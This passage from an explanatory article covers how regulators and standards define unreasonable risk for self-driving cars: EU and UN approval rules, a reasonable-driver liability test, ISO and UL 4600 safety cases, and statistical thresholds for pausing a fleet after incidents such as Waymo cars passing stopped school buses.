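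That regulation is for countries where an authority approves vehicles before sale. A parallel text covers countries with other systems, including the United States, each of which decides how to put it into national law. In January, NHTSA asked whether the draft conflicted with American standards (*Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, which by law must be specific and objective.

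### A total and a test for each scenario

The EU's rule is the most explicit about averages. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of manually driven vehicles in comparable services and situations. By that definition alone, a low enough overall risk would be sufficient.

But the regulation also requires the manufacturer to show separately, before approval, that the system will not increase risk overall and that it will not increase risk in any of the "safety relevant scenarios." The regulation lists roadworks among the things a car must be able to handle. The fleet that doubled deaths among road workers would therefore very probably fail, despite its 80% lower total.

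The overall test is still needed because a vehicle can pass every scenario and still have a large total risk, but it is hard to prove before launch that the total is low enough. The regulation suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, although manufacturers may justify another measure. At RAND's assumed speed of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would need 30 million hours without a death to support the target at 95% confidence, which would take 1,500 cars driving 12 hours a day about four and a half years. Proving the target separately for each scenario would take far longer, so approval has to depend largely on simulation, track tests and engineering arguments.

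Some of the regulation's requirements are much easier to check. At speeds of up to 60 km/h, a car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at normal walking speed. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h (12.4 mph) before impact. The Waymo that hit a child in Santa Monica had been going 17 mph, so it would have had to slow to about 4.6 mph or less. Waymo reported an impact speed of under 6 mph, so it is unclear whether the car would have passed. The regulation also requires cars to anticipate danger from hidden pedestrians, and NHTSA has raised a similar question about the car's speed before the child appeared.

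The EU currently limits each type of self-driving vehicle to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts this limit only for automated valet parking. Under the limit, a fleet the size of Waymo's, about 4,500 cars, would take three years to register if the cars were all one type.

The German Ethics Commission also required that the overall balance of risks be positive and that any remaining risks be technically unavoidable. A developer with a workable fix for the roadworks fault therefore could not justify leaving the fault in place by pointing to the fleet's good overall record. The commission's rules were advisory, but the EU regulation now has a counterpart to one of them, which opposes valuing people by personal characteristics in an unavoidable crash.

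### The reasonable driver

Widen and Koopman have proposed a legal test that would judge each crash separately, regardless of the fleet's overall crash record. A court would ask whether an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have avoided the harm in the same situation. If so, the manufacturer would be liable for negligence, as a careless human driver would be.

One advantage of the proposal is that an injured person would not have to find the fault in the software. If a car ran a red light, that would count as negligence whatever the reason. Proving a product defect in a machine-learning system can require expensive experts, and that expense is hard to justify for an ordinary collision.

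This test determines who pays for a crash, not whether the fleet may drive, so it avoids much of the objection that judging individual crashes leaves out the crashes that were avoided.

The result of comparing the car with a reasonable driver can depend on when the comparison begins. In the Santa Monica case, the car may look careful if it starts when the child appeared, but a court might decide that a reasonable driver would already have slowed down near the school. The proposal also offers no remedy when a car illegally passes a school bus without hurting anyone, so it cannot replace defect law.

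### Known and unknown hazards

Engineers usually take their definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions. In practice, companies assess each hazard and reduce its risk to an acceptable level. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard does not explicitly require companies to add up the risks from unrelated hazards.

ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise without a breakdown, divides scenarios into four groups.

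| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | The developer has shown that the car copes | The developer knows that the car copes badly |
| Unknown | The car would cope, but nobody has checked | The car would cope badly, and nobody knows it |

The developer has to fix known unsafe scenarios or keep the car out of them. It also has to search for unknown unsafe scenarios, through road driving, simulation and analysis, until the remaining risk is acceptable. The pickup under tow in Phoenix was an unknown unsafe scenario for Waymo until one of its cars hit the truck. The collision made the scenario known, and a successful software fix would have made it a known safe one.

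Nobody can list the unknown unsafe scenarios, so a developer can only estimate how often its cars will encounter one. The rule of three and Good-Turing estimation help, but only while the software and roads stay much the same. An update can make a known safe scenario unsafe again without anyone noticing, as happened when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses. Koopman and Widen observe that the standard assumes a developer can make its specifications complete enough before deployment. A heavy tail of rare scenarios would make that much harder.

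UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case. It lists many issues for the developer to consider and strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards. It counts injuries to people, property damage, and harm to animals as losses. But it sets no maximum crash rate, and the developer's own safety case defines what "safe" means. Koopman, who led the original drafting, acknowledges that this gives developers leeway. A critical outside reviewer is therefore very important. Under the UN rules, that reviewer is an approval authority or a designated assessor (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

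### The skeleton of a safety case

A safety case starts with one main claim, such as "these cars can drive without a human on this city's surface streets, with no unreasonable risk." The developer divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. A simplified version might look like this:

| Claim | Main evidence | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Total harm will be lower than with careful human drivers | Crash statistics from other cities, simulated crashes | A poor benchmark, or software or roads that differ too much |
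| The cars handle every known hazard acceptably | Hazard analysis, scenario tests in simulation and on a track | A missing hazard, or an unrealistic simulator |
| The cars recognize unfamiliar situations and the limits of their domain | Sensor tests, records of surprises on the road | Confident mistakes that never trigger caution |
| The service can cope when many cars need help at once | Emergency drills, tests with failed networks | An outage larger than any the company planned for |
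| Monitoring will reveal mistakes in the other claims | Logs of lapses and near misses, gradual software releases | Signals that arrive too late, or that nobody acts on |

All five claims have to hold, so excellent crash statistics, which mainly support the first, are not enough.

To show that the cars handle stopped school buses, the developer might simulate 3,000 encounters without an illegal pass. By the rule of three, this would put the failure rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, provided the simulated encounters are a fair sample of real ones. The developer would also need evidence about remote assistants, who can tell a correctly stopped car to go. It would have to recheck the argument after any update that affected how the car predicts other vehicles' movements.

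A safety case for a driverless car needs a separate argument that the car will stay within its domain. Koopman and Widen note that older safety cases often relied on a human operator for this, such as a pilot who avoids extreme weather, but a driverless car has no such operator.

Before each release, Waymo checks its software against internal approval criteria called its Safety Framework. It does not use its crash comparisons to decide whether its cars are "safe enough." Waymo relies on its safety case to show that this approval process is sound. The safety case sorts the system's possible hazards into categories and sets acceptance criteria for them.

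Waymo uses its crash record afterward to check whether this process worked, and argues that good results build confidence in the process for new cities. That argument is reasonable for total harm, but the same process approved the software that drove past school buses, so a good record is weaker evidence that the process catches particular faults. Waymo's dashboard describes the safety case but doesn't include the full argument, so the public cannot check it there.

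### When to pause a fleet

A safety case is a prediction that experience on the road can prove wrong. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to notify authorities without delay of serious events, including any crash in which someone needs medical assistance. Manufacturers have a month to report other problems that need a remedy, such as a vehicle driving outside its permitted domain or failing to reach a safe stop. They must also describe any previously unanticipated scenario that led them to fix a significant safety problem. Draft UN guidance also includes reporting thresholds, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Crossing a reporting threshold does not automatically take the cars off the road.

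California's Department of Motor Vehicles can immediately suspend a company's self-driving permit if it decides that the vehicles are not safe for public operation. It did this to Cruise in October 2023, and also accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The suspension rule has no numerical threshold, so the department can act after a single alarming event, but companies and the public cannot know in advance what will trigger a suspension. In April 2025, the department proposed rule changes that included milder measures, such as limits on fleet size, speed, location and weather. The freeway ban of November 2026 was a partial restriction of this kind.

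UL 4600 calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements used to check whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Each indicator has a numerical threshold, and crossing it puts the claim in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

Suppose a safety case claims that a fleet's cars illegally pass at most one in 10,000 stopped school buses, and the fleet meets 5,000 a week. The fleet should then average at most 0.5 illegal passes a week. The company agrees in advance that if there are four or more illegal passes in one week, it will keep its cars away from school bus routes during pickup and drop-off. If the claim is true, this rule would trigger falsely no more than about once in 11 years of school weeks. If a bad update made illegal passes ten times as common as the claim allows, the rule would have a 73% chance of triggering in the first week.

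Serious crashes would give a much slower warning. At Waymo's current rate and mileage, a rule that paused the fleet after two serious crashes in a week would cause a false alarm about once every 20 years. But if the rate of serious crashes rose tenfold, the rule would have only about a 7% chance of triggering in any given week.

The company would also need a rule for lifting the restriction. To show again, with 95% confidence, that illegal passes happen in no more than one in 10,000 encounters, it would need about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass. The cars would have that many in six weeks of normal service, but they would have none while they stay away from school buses. So the company would have to collect the evidence in simulation, on a test track or with safety drivers at the wheel.
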